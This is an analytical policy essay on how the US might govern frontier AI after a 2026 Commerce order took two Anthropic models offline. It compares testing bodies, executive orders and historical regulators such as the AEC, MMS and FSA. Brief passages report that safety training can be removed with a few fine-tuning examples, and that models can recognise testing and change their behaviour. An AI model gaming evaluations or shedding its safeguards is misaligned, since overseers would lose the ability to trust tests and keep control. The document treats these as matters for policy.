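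The speed of the order, its thin explanation and the hostility between the two sides all support them. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow some military uses of its models. A federal judge, Rita Lin, ruled in August that officials had acted illegally and had wanted to make an example of a critic, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). In September a divided appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon in a separate case under a different rule, as Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports. Neither ruling concerned the June order, and nobody has proved that spite motivated it.

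Some of the haste came from the legal form Lutnick used, an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review export licence applications, but Kessler told Congress that "is informed" letters don't require their sign-off. The officials who tested models also had little influence on the outcome, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. A statute that required written findings and a second opinion would have slowed the decision. To issue an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act, for example, the Secretary would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk, which a few minor flaws could hardly establish.

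The wrong-tool argument therefore better explains why the order shut down two models worldwide. It is weaker at explaining why officials acted on so little evidence, since people in a hurry can misread a good statute too. In the Pentagon case, officials exceeded the limits of the law they invoked, but because the law had limits, Judge Lin could enforce them.

In June, officials lacked the power to make a developer repair its product. Congress could give that power to a developers' supervisor without changing chip controls. If officials may use their powers hastily, it also matters how many they hold. An official who could also have cut off Anthropic's chips would have had even more leverage in the private negotiations that ended the dispute.

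### Models that nobody can recall

Anthropic could switch off Fable because the weights were on servers it controlled. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no order can switch the model off. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* notes that two Chinese laboratories released capable new models around the week of the ban, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code and Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2. It accepts that the releases don't prove that these models matched Mythos, and that an export control can still gain time.

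Most testing has to happen before a model's weights are published. The evaluator should assume that safeguards won't survive, because removing them takes little effort. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that a few dozen training examples can undo a model's safeguards within minutes. A developer that tests a model only with its safeguards in place learns very little about what it is about to publish, so a useful test first removes the refusals and then measures what the model can do with good tools and extra training.

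If the stripped-down model proves dangerous, the developer can keep the weights private and sell hosted access. If the danger comes from cyber abilities, it could also delay releasing the weights while software owners fix the flaws the model can find. A delay helps less with pathogens, since nobody can make people resistant to them in a few months.

The tests also have to allow for later gains in capability, because better software and further training can make a published model more capable a year later, when the evaluator can no longer do anything about it. With a hosted model, the developer can test again and tighten the safeguards. An authority should therefore require a wider margin of safety before it accepts publication, and it needs the power to object before the weights go online. In the United States, any such power would face the objection that licensing publication violates free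 speech.

Export law is of little use for governing the release of model weights because it generally exempts published software and technology. The exemption protects free access to information, but under the Diffusion Rule a developer would have needed a licence to send a frontier model privately to one company in Shanghai and none to post the same file publicly. Whoever judges the test results should decide whether to allow publication. American export officials also have no authority over weights that a Chinese company trains and releases at home, except through the chips it uses.

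Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open weights may reduce safety. Few countries can train their own frontier models, so many depend on models they can download and adapt. He expects that if governments cut off that supply without offering an alternative, people will turn to informal channels or to suppliers outside Western regulation, where nobody can monitor what they do. Rasser similarly worries that sudden American shutdowns of hosted models will push customers towards Chinese ones.

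The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Gomes points to a smuggling ring that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and to a Gartner survey in which 69 percent of cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that staff were using prohibited AI tools. These examples show people evading restrictions, but not that the total danger was higher than it would have been without them. A restriction can be worth having even if some people evade it. His argument is strongest for ordinary models, where a ban would heavily burden many honest users and prevent little harm. It is much weaker for the first open model that could help somebody make a pathogen, because even a few months' delay would be valuable in that case.

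He also notes that retraining is a problem for closed models too. In 2024 Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's customisation service to break the safety training of one of its hosted models with ten examples, for less than $0.20. But OpenAI can inspect what customers submit to that service and close their accounts, whereas the publisher of open weights can do neither.

Gomes would keep weights widely available and move the controls into hardware. Chips would prove to an outside body what kind of work they were doing, and large jobs without such proof would face limits on computing power. Of all the approaches to published weights, this one gives the best reason to govern weights and chips together, since rules could be enforced only through the chips. It would take years, because chips already in use would have to be replaced or adapted, and Gomes acknowledges that it would raise privacy questions.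 It could eventually stop somebody from running a stolen or published frontier model for millions of users, but it wouldn't stop them from running a small model on a laptop or a large one on a handful of older chips.

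## Whether the body that tests models should have power over them

CAISI, the US government's model-testing office, seems to have tested Anthropic's models only days before the Commerce Department's order took them offline in June 2026. Transformer reports that advisers, cabinet members and business leaders with access to the president competed to shape the decision, and that CAISI's findings had little influence. CAISI had just as little influence later that month, when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

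People who want testers to have powers think this usually happens to an office that can only advise, because officials and developers can both ignore it. If CAISI found a serious weakness a week before a launch and the company disagreed, CAISI could do little except tell somebody else in government.

The argument against giving testers powers is that companies will cooperate more freely with a body that can't punish them. To test an unreleased model properly, testers need early access, often with the safeguards switched off, and help from the engineers who built it. If a bad result could stop a launch worth billions of dollars, the company's lawyers would want to control what the testers saw. Politicians would also have more reason to pressure the testers, because more would depend on the result.

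A legal right of access, like the one the EU's AI Office has, can replace some of this goodwill. It gives testers access to the model, but it can't make engineers tell them about odd behaviour they have noticed.

The June episode weakens the argument about cooperation. CAISI had no powers, but the Secretary who oversees it did. The head of BIS told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation, but did not say who had done it. As long as one Secretary controls both the testers and a way to shut a model down, a developer can't assume it is safe to show the testers a weakness.

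### Two testers without powers

The UK's AISI is the best comparison for CAISI, because it has no regulatory powers either.

| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | An office in the Commerce Department, with no statute of its own | An office in the science ministry, with no statute of its own |
| Funding in 2026 | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan | Between $80 million and $90 million |
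| Relative staff size | Under a third of AISI's | Over three times CAISI's |
| Access to unreleased models | By agreement with developers | By agreement with developers |
| Publication of results | The administration stopped it in June | Continues |
| Route to decision-makers | Reportedly an informal one to the White House | The National Cyber Security Centre, and an AISI officer who advises the prime minister |

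The British budget is an estimate based on two comparisons with CAISI's. Transformer counts the loan and puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, while ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) leaves the loan out and puts AISI's budget at about eight times CAISI's.

AISI's extra money appears to produce results. Transformer notes that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. CAISI may have found flaws that it and the companies did not disclose, which could explain some of the difference. AISI also seems to have more influence in its government than CAISI has in its own. It works with other agencies, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the prime minister's AI adviser.

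A tester can therefore have influence without formal powers if it has money, skilled staff and government leaders who listen to it. That influence is fragile, because a new prime minister could choose another adviser and no statute prevents the government from closing AISI.

A government can quickly weaken an office that tests models, as happened to CAISI. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer says that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department deleted, without explanation, the part of its website describing CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet,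 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, who runs CAISI's parent institute, became acting head.

By November CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but it still had no permanent head and had not resumed publishing. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could now change or bury its findings. Others think the link could bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money.

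Power over models could give CAISI some of the influence it lacked at the White House in June. But it could also make outsiders less likely to believe a reassuring result, and an informal arrangement may leave no record of who asked for what.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order of June 2, 2026 gave the central testing role to the NSA and only a consulting role to CAISI's parent institute. The NSA's classified cyber benchmark determines which models the voluntary scheme covers.

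The White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* lets a developer ask whether a model still in development would qualify before deciding whether to offer the 30 days of access. The government also helps choose the trusted partners that receive the model next. These can include operators of critical infrastructure that need time to strengthen their defences. The order calls for protecting the developer's trade secrets during the review.

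A developer can't opt out of being classified, even if it declines to give access. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, raised this objection in a post that Breaking Defense (2026) quotes. He added that companies can neither see nor contest the NSA's benchmark. The order directs officials to share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", and it gives nobody a right to enforce its terms in court. Although the classification carries no penalty, it could easily affect how officials with other powers treat the company.

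The clause ruling out a licensing system limits only what officials can do under the order's section on frontier models. Another clause preserves all of agencies' existing legal powers, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them against Anthropic.

Before the administration cut the review period from 90 days to 30, some industry officials wanted it to be 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* mentions reports that an early draft of the order would also have made the review mandatory.

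The administration finished its framework for carrying out the order by the August 1 deadline. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). But the White House would not tell the public what the framework contained, although only the benchmark and thresholds are classified. The framework was still confidential in September. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even say that one took place.

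Public information about participation comes mainly from the companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company had submitted its Astra model and that the process had been "productive". This is some evidence that the June order did not end cooperation. But OpenAI had seen what the government did to Anthropic, so it may have cooperated as much out of caution as goodwill.

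The benchmark has to be secret so that developers can't train for it, but that doesn't explain why the procedure has to be secret too. Three of the companies under review have seen at least a draft of the rules, but nobody outside can check whether officials follow them.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider with technical knowledge can catch a mistake. There are no public criteria for choosing trusted partners either. According to Tom's Hardware, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warned that an administration could use its influence over early access against companies it dislikes.

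### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The White House accord of September 2026 is not binding, and ABC News notes that the administration has not said how it will monitor whether companies keep their promises. The companies have promised to hire outside auditors, but those auditors will be working for the companies they audit.

Consumer protection law might provide a sanction. The Federal Trade Commission can act against businesses that deceive the public, so a company that advertised an audit it never had would risk enforcement action, though one that quietly hired a lenient auditor probably would not.

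The Super Intelligence Force has no legal powers of its own either. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that its head, Jay Clayton, is also the director of national intelligence. The force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*. It will study how the government could use its existing powers to respond better to AI breaches, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026).

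The force's leaders do have powers in their other jobs. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Emil Michael is the Pentagon's chief technology officer. A company could refuse a request from the force, but it would be refusing people who can open an investigation or influence what the military buys.

The membership also illustrates both pressures that worry critics. Scott Kupor, another of the leaders, was a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. Rasser recalls that Michael once called Anthropic's chief executive "a liar" with "a god-complex". These facts don't show that either man will be unfair, but because the force works mostly through informal contact, a company that suspected favouritism or spite might have no written decision to challenge.

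### How much power to add

The most cautious proposal in Congress would establish CAISI in law without giving it any authority over developers. The House Science Committee approved the AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, by 29 votes to 0 in June 2026, according to Mondaq. The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) authorises $20 million a year and lets CAISI hire up to 15 experts outside the normal pay rules. CAISI's director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council, which might have got its views heard in June. Testing would remain voluntary, and the office would close after five years unless Congress renewed it.

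To encourage cooperation, the bill would bar federal, state and local governments from regulating a company's related activities using information the company gave the office. A developer could therefore be frank with the testers. But if its documents showed that a model could help design a pathogen, a regulator could not act on the copies the testers had received and would have to get the same facts some other way.

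The reason for joining evaluation to the other tasks is that officials could use what the testers learn, and this clause would remove much of that benefit. The bill is unclear about whether the clause covers the office's own test results. A company's lawyers would argue that it does, because the testers needed the company's model to produce them.

The bill does less to protect the office from politicians. It lets the director publish assessments but doesn't require it, so another administration could stop publication just as this one did. It also gives the director no fixed term.

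OpenAI went further in a blueprint it published in June. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) explains that CAISI would have to evaluate covered models before release but could not block them. If CAISI missed a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The requirement would therefore depend on CAISI's staffing, and an administration that disliked it could defeat it by leaving posts empty. Khan also objects that CAISI would develop its methods for measuring loss of control with the firms whose models it was evaluating. Anthropic's framework, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse a release that failed its tests.

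Rasser argues that creating a credible evaluator and creating the authority to act on its findings are separate problems for Congress. He proposes a statutory agency with CAISI as its technical core. The agency would normally have 30 days to review a model before release, with outside validation and written findings. For an acute threat, it could conduct an emergency review in 72 hours and then issue a temporary order, but it would have to give a written determination within 30 days. Courts could review an order, and it would lapse if the agency missed its deadline.

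These time limits alone would not have helped Anthropic much. Its models were offline for 18 days, well within the 30 that Rasser allows. The agency would more likely have helped by having someone independent check Amazon's finding.

The agency would also help when the test-case developer's safeguards proved weak. If the threat was credible and acute, the agency could issue a temporary order requiring a repair without finding that catastrophe was imminent. The order would do nothing about the copied weights.

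Rasser expects critics to say that industry would capture such an agency or that politicians would control it. He replies that the present system is already captured, since one company's unvalidated claim helped to shut down another company's product. That is a good argument for having an institution, but it doesn't show that the new one would stay independent. He relies partly on fixed terms for its leaders, but these may do little, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that Congress could not protect the single head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from dismissal by the president. Written findings are probably a stronger protection, because a new director can't easily remove them from the record.

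### Private assessors

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that the government authorise and oversee several private bodies that check AI developers. A developer could choose to join one. If the body certified that the developer met a heightened standard of care, the developer would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing its models. Ball thinks a central regulator would adapt too slowly, and that nobody yet knows which methods of checking work best, so different bodies should try different ones.

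California legislators took up similar ideas in 2025. As introduced by Senator Jerry McNerney, SB 813 would have let the state's Attorney General designate private bodies to certify developers. Certified developers would have had a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. AB 1405, from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would require auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would publish a list of them and take complaints about misconduct. Illinois has gone further than either bill in one respect with SB 315, which, according to Mondaq, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier models.

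Private bodies have several advantages. They can pay engineers far more than the civil service can, and the White House can't dismiss their directors. If one is careless, the others may still do good work. They could also pass safety information between developers. Ball points out that antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to share this information directly.

The main objection is that an assessor paid by the company it assesses has a reason to be lenient, and if developers can choose among several assessors, the strictest may lose business. Ball recognises the danger of a race to the bottom and says his proposal includes safeguards against it. The danger is unusually great because the market has so few customers. Khan counts roughly five frontier laboratories, so losing one client could cost an assessor a fifth of its income or more.

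The protection from lawsuits is the developer's main reason to join, but it limits victims' right to sue. If the test-case developer held a certificate when its safeguards failed, a hospital whose network a customer attacked might be unable to sue. It is less clear whether somebody harmed by the stolen copy could, since a thief isn't a customer. A very careless developer could also stay outside the scheme and risk being sued.

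A mandatory scheme avoids that last problem. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations urged the Senate to require independent audits of advanced models and to have the government, not the companies, set the standards. The FRONTIER Act would also make the use of licensed verifiers mandatory, but only for the largest developers. Neither approach removes the conflict of interest if the developer still chooses and pays the assessor.

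Someone other than the developers could pay for assessments. The Federation of American Scientists suggests using federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE and MIT, to assess models under the June order. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so the centres don't depend on fees from developers, and they already have secure facilities and cleared staff. But they would depend on the Defense Department, which has had a dispute with Anthropic. Another option is for the government to charge every large developer a fee and assign the assessors itself, so that an assessor would lose nothing by reporting unfavourable findings about one company.

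Khan suggests that with so few laboratories, government assessors might be quicker to set up than a private assessment industry, and more independent. That seems right for tests that use classified information about weapons. Private firms are better suited to checking whether a company follows its own procedures, because that work takes many hours but requires little classified information.

### Capture and political control

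Each arrangement leaves the tester exposed in a different way.

| Arrangement | How industry could influence it | How politicians could influence it |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI in late 2026 | Developers decide whether to give access | The administration can replace its head and stop it from publishing |
| NSA designation under the June order | Developers can decline to give access | Officials classify models in secret |
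| H.R. 9363 | Companies can veto publication of what they provide | The director has no fixed term |
| Rasser's agency | It would need developers' technical knowledge | A president may be able to dismiss its head |
| Assessors paid by developers | Clients could move to a gentler assessor | The government grants their authority and could withdraw it |
| Federally funded research centres | They take no fees from developers | The Defense Department pays them |

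The evidence of political control is more direct. Within a few months, the White House removed a CAISI director and the administration stopped publication. CAISI had no power over developers at the time, which counts against the idea that a testing body can stay out of politics by not having such power. Political control would matter more, though, if the body did have it.

The evidence of capture is mostly circumstantial. Industry officials lobbied for a shorter review and got one, though not as short as some had wanted. Trump had his own reason for shortening it, since he had said he did not want the government to slow innovation. Nobody has shown that a developer persuaded CAISI, AISI or the NSA to change a result. Most results are secret, so this would be hard to show even if it had happened.

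Systematic comparisons are only beginning. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) rates six ways of overseeing AI, including AISI, against standards from political theory. Rost finds that people's ability to understand and contest decisions is strained more consistently than the ability to correct the systems. The ratings are one analyst's judgments, and Rost says six cases can't show what causes the pattern.

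Rost also notes that recent models can recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour, a problem that independence can't solve. An agency with the power to block releases could therefore clear a dangerous model, and the public would trust its approval more than an adviser's opinion. This is a reason to let the agency reopen a decision after release, when it can see how the model behaves in ordinary use.

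Publication would make both kinds of influence easier to detect. The administration could silence CAISI without changing any law, because no law required CAISI to publish. Congress could require the tester to release a short public summary of each assessment within, say, 60 days, and to send the full version to the relevant committees. Some details would have to stay classified. But if a summary did not appear, or differed from the version Congress received, people outside the administration would know.

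## What merging and splitting regulators has done in other fields

American lawmakers seldom choose between one regulator and several from scratch. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) explains that Congress tends to assign powers piecemeal, partly because each committee wants work for the agencies it oversees, and that the results are hard to undo. At the time, fifteen federal agencies had a part in food safety. In a reply, Biber (2012) describes a permanent choice between combining decisions on different issues and splitting them up.

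Freeman and Rossi doubt that merging agencies achieves much by itself. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress combined more than forty agencies in the Department of Homeland Security. Disputes over who investigated drug trafficking continued, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned that these disputes could put officers in danger. Freeman and Rossi argue that merging the American financial regulators would likewise turn a problem between agencies into a problem inside one. The same could happen in a single AI office if evaluators and chip investigators worked under separate managers and kept separate files.

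They prefer to make agencies consult each other. A law that says an agency "may consult" another adds little, because the agency could usually do that anyway. The Endangered Species Act is much stronger because it requires agencies to consult the federal wildlife services about major projects. An agency that ignores the advice risks penalties and defeat in court, so the advice works almost like a veto. Congress could give AI evaluators similar influence over chip licences without moving any staff to a new office. It would also have to allow more court review, since export law now excludes most of it.

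Camacho and Glicksman (2020), in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*, warn against confusing whether agencies' powers overlap with whether the agencies coordinate. Agencies may work closely together or not communicate at all, whether their jobs are distinct or the same. Lawmakers who confuse overlap with coordination may merge agencies when requiring them to share files would have been enough.

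None of this settles which tasks belong together, but the most useful idea here is that of conflicting missions. In the 2009 article *Too Many Things to Do*, Biber argued that an agency with several goals tends to neglect the ones that are hard to measure and get in the way of its main goal. A drilling agency, for example, can report how many permits it issued this year but can't count the blowouts it prevented. If safety has its own agency, the conflict remains, but the minister hears about it as an open disagreement between agencies instead of a middle manager settling it quietly.

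### The Atomic Energy Commission

A 1954 law made the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for building nuclear weapons, encouraging private companies to generate nuclear power, and protecting the public from the hazards. Walker (2000), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999*, calls these functions "in many respects inseparable and incompatible". Walker was the official historian of the agency that later took over the safety work.

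The conflict appeared within two years. In 1956, a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder, an advanced type of reactor, within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside safety advisers reported that they had too little information to be confident the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The commissioners granted a construction permit anyway. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was harmed.

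A more serious episode concerned emergency cooling, the system that floods a reactor's core with water if the normal supply fails. By 1967 the AEC knew that molten fuel could break out of the containment building if this system did not work. It planned a test reactor to find out, but took money from that project and other safety research to pay for work on breeder reactors. In small-scale experiments in 1970 and 1971, about 90 percent of the emergency water ran out through the break that had caused the leak. The model core was only nine inches long, against 144 inches in a power reactor, so the results proved little about real plants. But the AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even from the congressional committee that supervised it. The AEC's chairman was then asking President Nixon to support the breeder.

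The AEC also resisted taking on new powers. When members of Congress wanted it to regulate the hot water that reactors discharged into rivers, it opposed their bills unless coal and oil plants had to meet the same conditions, because it feared that nuclear power would lose business. A regulator without a promotional role would have had less reason to object. But Walker credits the AEC's safety staff with having high standards and imposing requirements that the industry fought.

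Critics had wanted to split the Atomic Energy Commission for years, but the energy crisis of 1973–74 prompted the change. Nixon asked Congress for a new body that could concentrate on licensing reactors, presumably faster. President Ford signed the law on October 11, 1974, and the two successors opened on January 19, 1975, according to Wellock and Boyle (2025) in *Atomic Fission*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over the promotional work until it became part of the new Energy Department in 1977.

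The split helped because nobody with a reactor programme to protect could now overrule the safety regulators, but the regulators' habits were slower to change. In March 1979 about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that the NRC was so preoccupied with licensing plants that it had not given safety as a whole primary consideration. In the section of its report headed *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, it found that some of the "old promotional philosophy" had survived the split.

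The accident also exposed a failure to share information within a single agency. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had put the reports together. The NRC then created an office to study operating data and stationed at least two inspectors at every plant. A single AI regime could have the same trouble sharing information, although its supporters expect information to move freely once everyone has the same employer.

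The NRC is nevertheless the best precedent for joining the three AI tasks. From the start it oversaw reactor safety and the protection of nuclear material against theft and sabotage, and it licensed nuclear exports. All three tasks were meant to prevent harm, and Walker describes no conflict among them like the one that damaged the AEC. The precedent is imperfect because other departments also control exports of nuclear technology, and because few companies sell reactor fuel abroad, whereas data centres everywhere need AI chips.

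CAISI faces a weaker version of the AEC's conflict, because it builds no models and subsidises no developers. But Mehta (2026) points out in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that the government redirected CAISI towards standards and innovation in 2025, and that this focus would complicate any duty to report safety problems. The International Atomic Energy Agency still both promotes nuclear energy and inspects nuclear facilities.

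### The Minerals Management Service

The US Interior Department's Minerals Management Service (MMS), created in 1982, regulated offshore drilling safety, leased the seabed to oil companies and collected the government's share of the proceeds. In April 2010 an explosion destroyed the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico. It killed eleven people, and nearly five million barrels of oil escaped over the next three months, according to AP's *Trump administration to rejoin offshore drilling agencies separated after 2010 Gulf oil spill* (2026).

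The national commission that investigated the spill found that MMS had a "built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" (Safety+Health, *Blame to go around*). Bob Graham, one of the commission's chairmen, said the conflict had consistently led to "revenue trumping safety" (ENR, *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*). Two years before the spill, the department's inspector general had reported that staff took gifts from energy companies, steered contracts to favoured clients, and had sex and used drugs with company employees. The worst of this misconduct involved staff who handled royalties rather than those who inspected rigs.

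The commission found that MMS, besides having a conflict of interest, lacked money, technical expertise and adequate rules. A 2010 Interior Department review counted 55 inspectors for about 3,000 facilities in the Gulf. With so few inspectors, an agency with no interest in revenue would still have struggled.

By late 2011 the department had split MMS into three. Mondaq's *Coming Full Circle* reports that the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management leased the seabed, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement inspected the rigs, and a third office collected the money. An earlier reorganisation had not satisfied the commission's chairmen, because every division still reported to the same senior official. Their complaint also applies to the FRONTIER Act, under which the supervisor of developers and BIS would answer to the same Secretary.

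The commission also wanted fees on drilling leases to help pay for a safety agency, according to JURIST's *National Commission on BP Deepwater Horizon oil spill releases final report* (2011), apparently because a new agency would need money to inspect many more rigs than the old one. In 2016, GAO found that the safety bureau's restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses, and that the bureau still relied on pre-spill policies when it investigated incidents and enforced the rules.

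The government has now largely undone the split. As recently as 2023, it reinforced the split by moving responsibility for the safety of offshore wind farms from the leasing bureau to the safety bureau (Schuler (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*). In April 2026 the department announced that it would combine the two bureaus in a Marine Minerals Administration. In July, senior lawmakers asked for an investigation and warned that the merger could weaken oversight (Northey and Stevenson (2026), in *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*). Five days after that report, Stevenson (2026) reported in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* that the department had gone ahead.

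The department's reasons for the merger, less duplication and better decisions from leasing through inspection, resemble the case for a single AI regime. The department has promised "no regulatory rollbacks", according to Rigzone's *DOI Plans to Merge BSEE, BOEM*. The industry's trade association is surely right that two agencies administering one statute can easily cause delay and inconsistency. Nobody knows yet how the merger has affected safety.

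Revenue collection stays separate, so the department has not rebuilt MMS entirely. But a law now requires 30 lease sales in the Gulf and six in Alaska over the coming decades, and the head of the merged agency will have to deliver them on schedule. Success in preventing blowouts has no comparable measure, so Biber's theory predicts that prevention will suffer.

### British financial supervision

The British government merged two tasks meant to protect the public. One is to check that banks and insurers are sound enough to survive losses. The other is to check their conduct, meaning whether they treat customers fairly and act honestly in markets.

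In 1997 the new Labour government decided to combine nine bodies, including the Bank of England's supervisors, into what became the Financial Services Authority (FSA). Banks, insurers and investment firms had grown into large groups, and each regulator saw only part of them. Clive Briault, an FSA official, argued in 1999 that a single regulator could examine a whole group, use its staff more efficiently and resolve conflicts between its aims internally. People who want a single AI regulator make much the same case. Michael Taylor's 1995 pamphlet *Twin Peaks* had proposed a different design, with one body to keep the financial system stable and another to protect consumers. Economists still call that arrangement "twin peaks".

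The FSA took up its full powers in December 2001. In September 2007 customers queued in the street to withdraw their savings from Northern Rock, a mortgage bank, and a year later the government had to rescue the Royal Bank of Scotland. A parliamentary committee concluded that the FSA had systematically failed in its duty over Northern Rock. According to the FSA's own 2011 report on the Royal Bank of Scotland, only one of the 61 major topics its board discussed between January 2006 and July 2007 concerned the soundness of banks.

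Conduct took up the FSA board's time, though nobody there had an interest in banks failing. Customers who had bought unsuitable pensions and mortgages complained to the regulator, newspapers and their members of parliament, while hardly anyone complains about a bank's thin capital during a boom. Politicians had also pressed the FSA to regulate the City of London lightly, and two separate regulators would have faced the same pressure.

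The 1997 reform also took bank supervision away from the Bank of England, which still had to lend to banks in an emergency. When Northern Rock ran short of cash, the Bank, the FSA and the Treasury each held part of the authority to respond, and they responded slowly. Critics can therefore blame the crisis on the separation of supervision from emergency lending or on the reform's merger of two other tasks.

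From April 2013 a new law made the Prudential Regulation Authority, inside the Bank of England, responsible for the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority responsible for conduct. The law requires the two to coordinate, but it lets the Prudential Regulation Authority stop the conduct regulator from taking an action that would threaten financial stability. Conduct regulation could plausibly create such a threat. British banks have paid more than £38 billion in compensation for mis-selling one product, payment protection insurance, and these payments reduced the capital that protected the banks from failure.

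Britain has since had no banking crisis on the scale of 2008. But London Capital & Finance collapsed in 2019 after selling £237 million of risky bonds to about 11,600 people. An official inquiry found that the conduct regulator had failed to supervise the company properly, although conduct was now its main job.

An AI regulator responsible for both catastrophic risk and ordinary fraud committed with AI would receive thousands of complaints about fake voices and stolen savings and almost none about pathogens. Its board could soon spend its meetings as the FSA's did. The FRONTIER Act avoids this by leaving ordinary fraud to prosecutors and the states.

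After 2008, the US Congress left most of the country's financial regulators in place and created a council of their heads, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, to look for dangers that no single regulator would notice. The council can designate a company as important enough for stricter supervision. Mehta notes that the government tightened its approach to designation in 2023 and proposed a partial reversal in 2026, so a council of this kind changes its policies as politics change. The Super Intelligence Force, which has no statute, could change its policies even more easily.

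### When aims compete

At the AEC and MMS, doing one job well made the other harder. An alarming safety test could threaten the reactor programme, and a rig shut down for safety earned no royalties. The FSA's two jobs usually did not conflict in this way, but the same board had to divide its attention between them. These cases suggest asking of any proposed merger whether officials who did one job well would often have to disappoint superiors who cared about the other.

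| Jobs that an AI authority might combine | Nearest precedent | Relation between the aims |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models and promoting the AI industry | AEC | They conflict, because a bad result hurts the industry |
| Judging the danger of chip sales and earning fees from them | MMS | They conflict, because a refusal costs money |
| Preventing catastrophe and policing everyday fraud | FSA | They rarely conflict, but complaints favour fraud |
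| Testing models and setting security for their weights | NRC after 1975 | They support each other, because the test shows what needs guarding |

None of the three tasks of AI regulation involves promoting an industry or raising revenue. The American cases are therefore weaker evidence against combining those tasks than against combining them in a department with a stake in sales. Almost every proposal in Congress would put the new AI regulator in the Commerce Department, which also promotes American exports. ControlAI's preference for an agency outside Commerce has more historical support than its wish to license everything.

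Merging compute accountability with safety evaluation and misuse prevention could still create a conflict of aims, because chip licensing also serves trade goals. This favours the developer-centred design over a full merger. If Congress gave BIS a purely protective mission, this objection would be much weaker.

Keeping the agency that enforces rules separate from the body that hears objections also seems worthwhile under any design. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration writes and enforces American workplace rules, but a separate commission hears employers who contest a violation. Freeman and Rossi cite this as a division that Congress made on purpose and that closer coordination could undermine. The July text of the FRONTIER Act has no similar division, since the Secretary who issued a provisional order would also judge the developer's objections to it.

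### The pathogen test

American rules on dangerous pathogens are a test of the distinction, because they cover three protective tasks that the government has kept separate. If compatible tasks belong together, dividing them should leave gaps and bring few benefits.

Laboratory safety depends mainly on a manual of good practice and on guidelines that bind institutions receiving money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Security falls under the Federal Select Agent Program, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Agriculture Department run together. The program controls who may hold any of several dozen dangerous agents and toxins. Funding agencies apply the policies for overseeing risky research, such as experiments that could make a virus more transmissible. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement for the latest of these policies and asked for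 a plan to cover research done without federal money.

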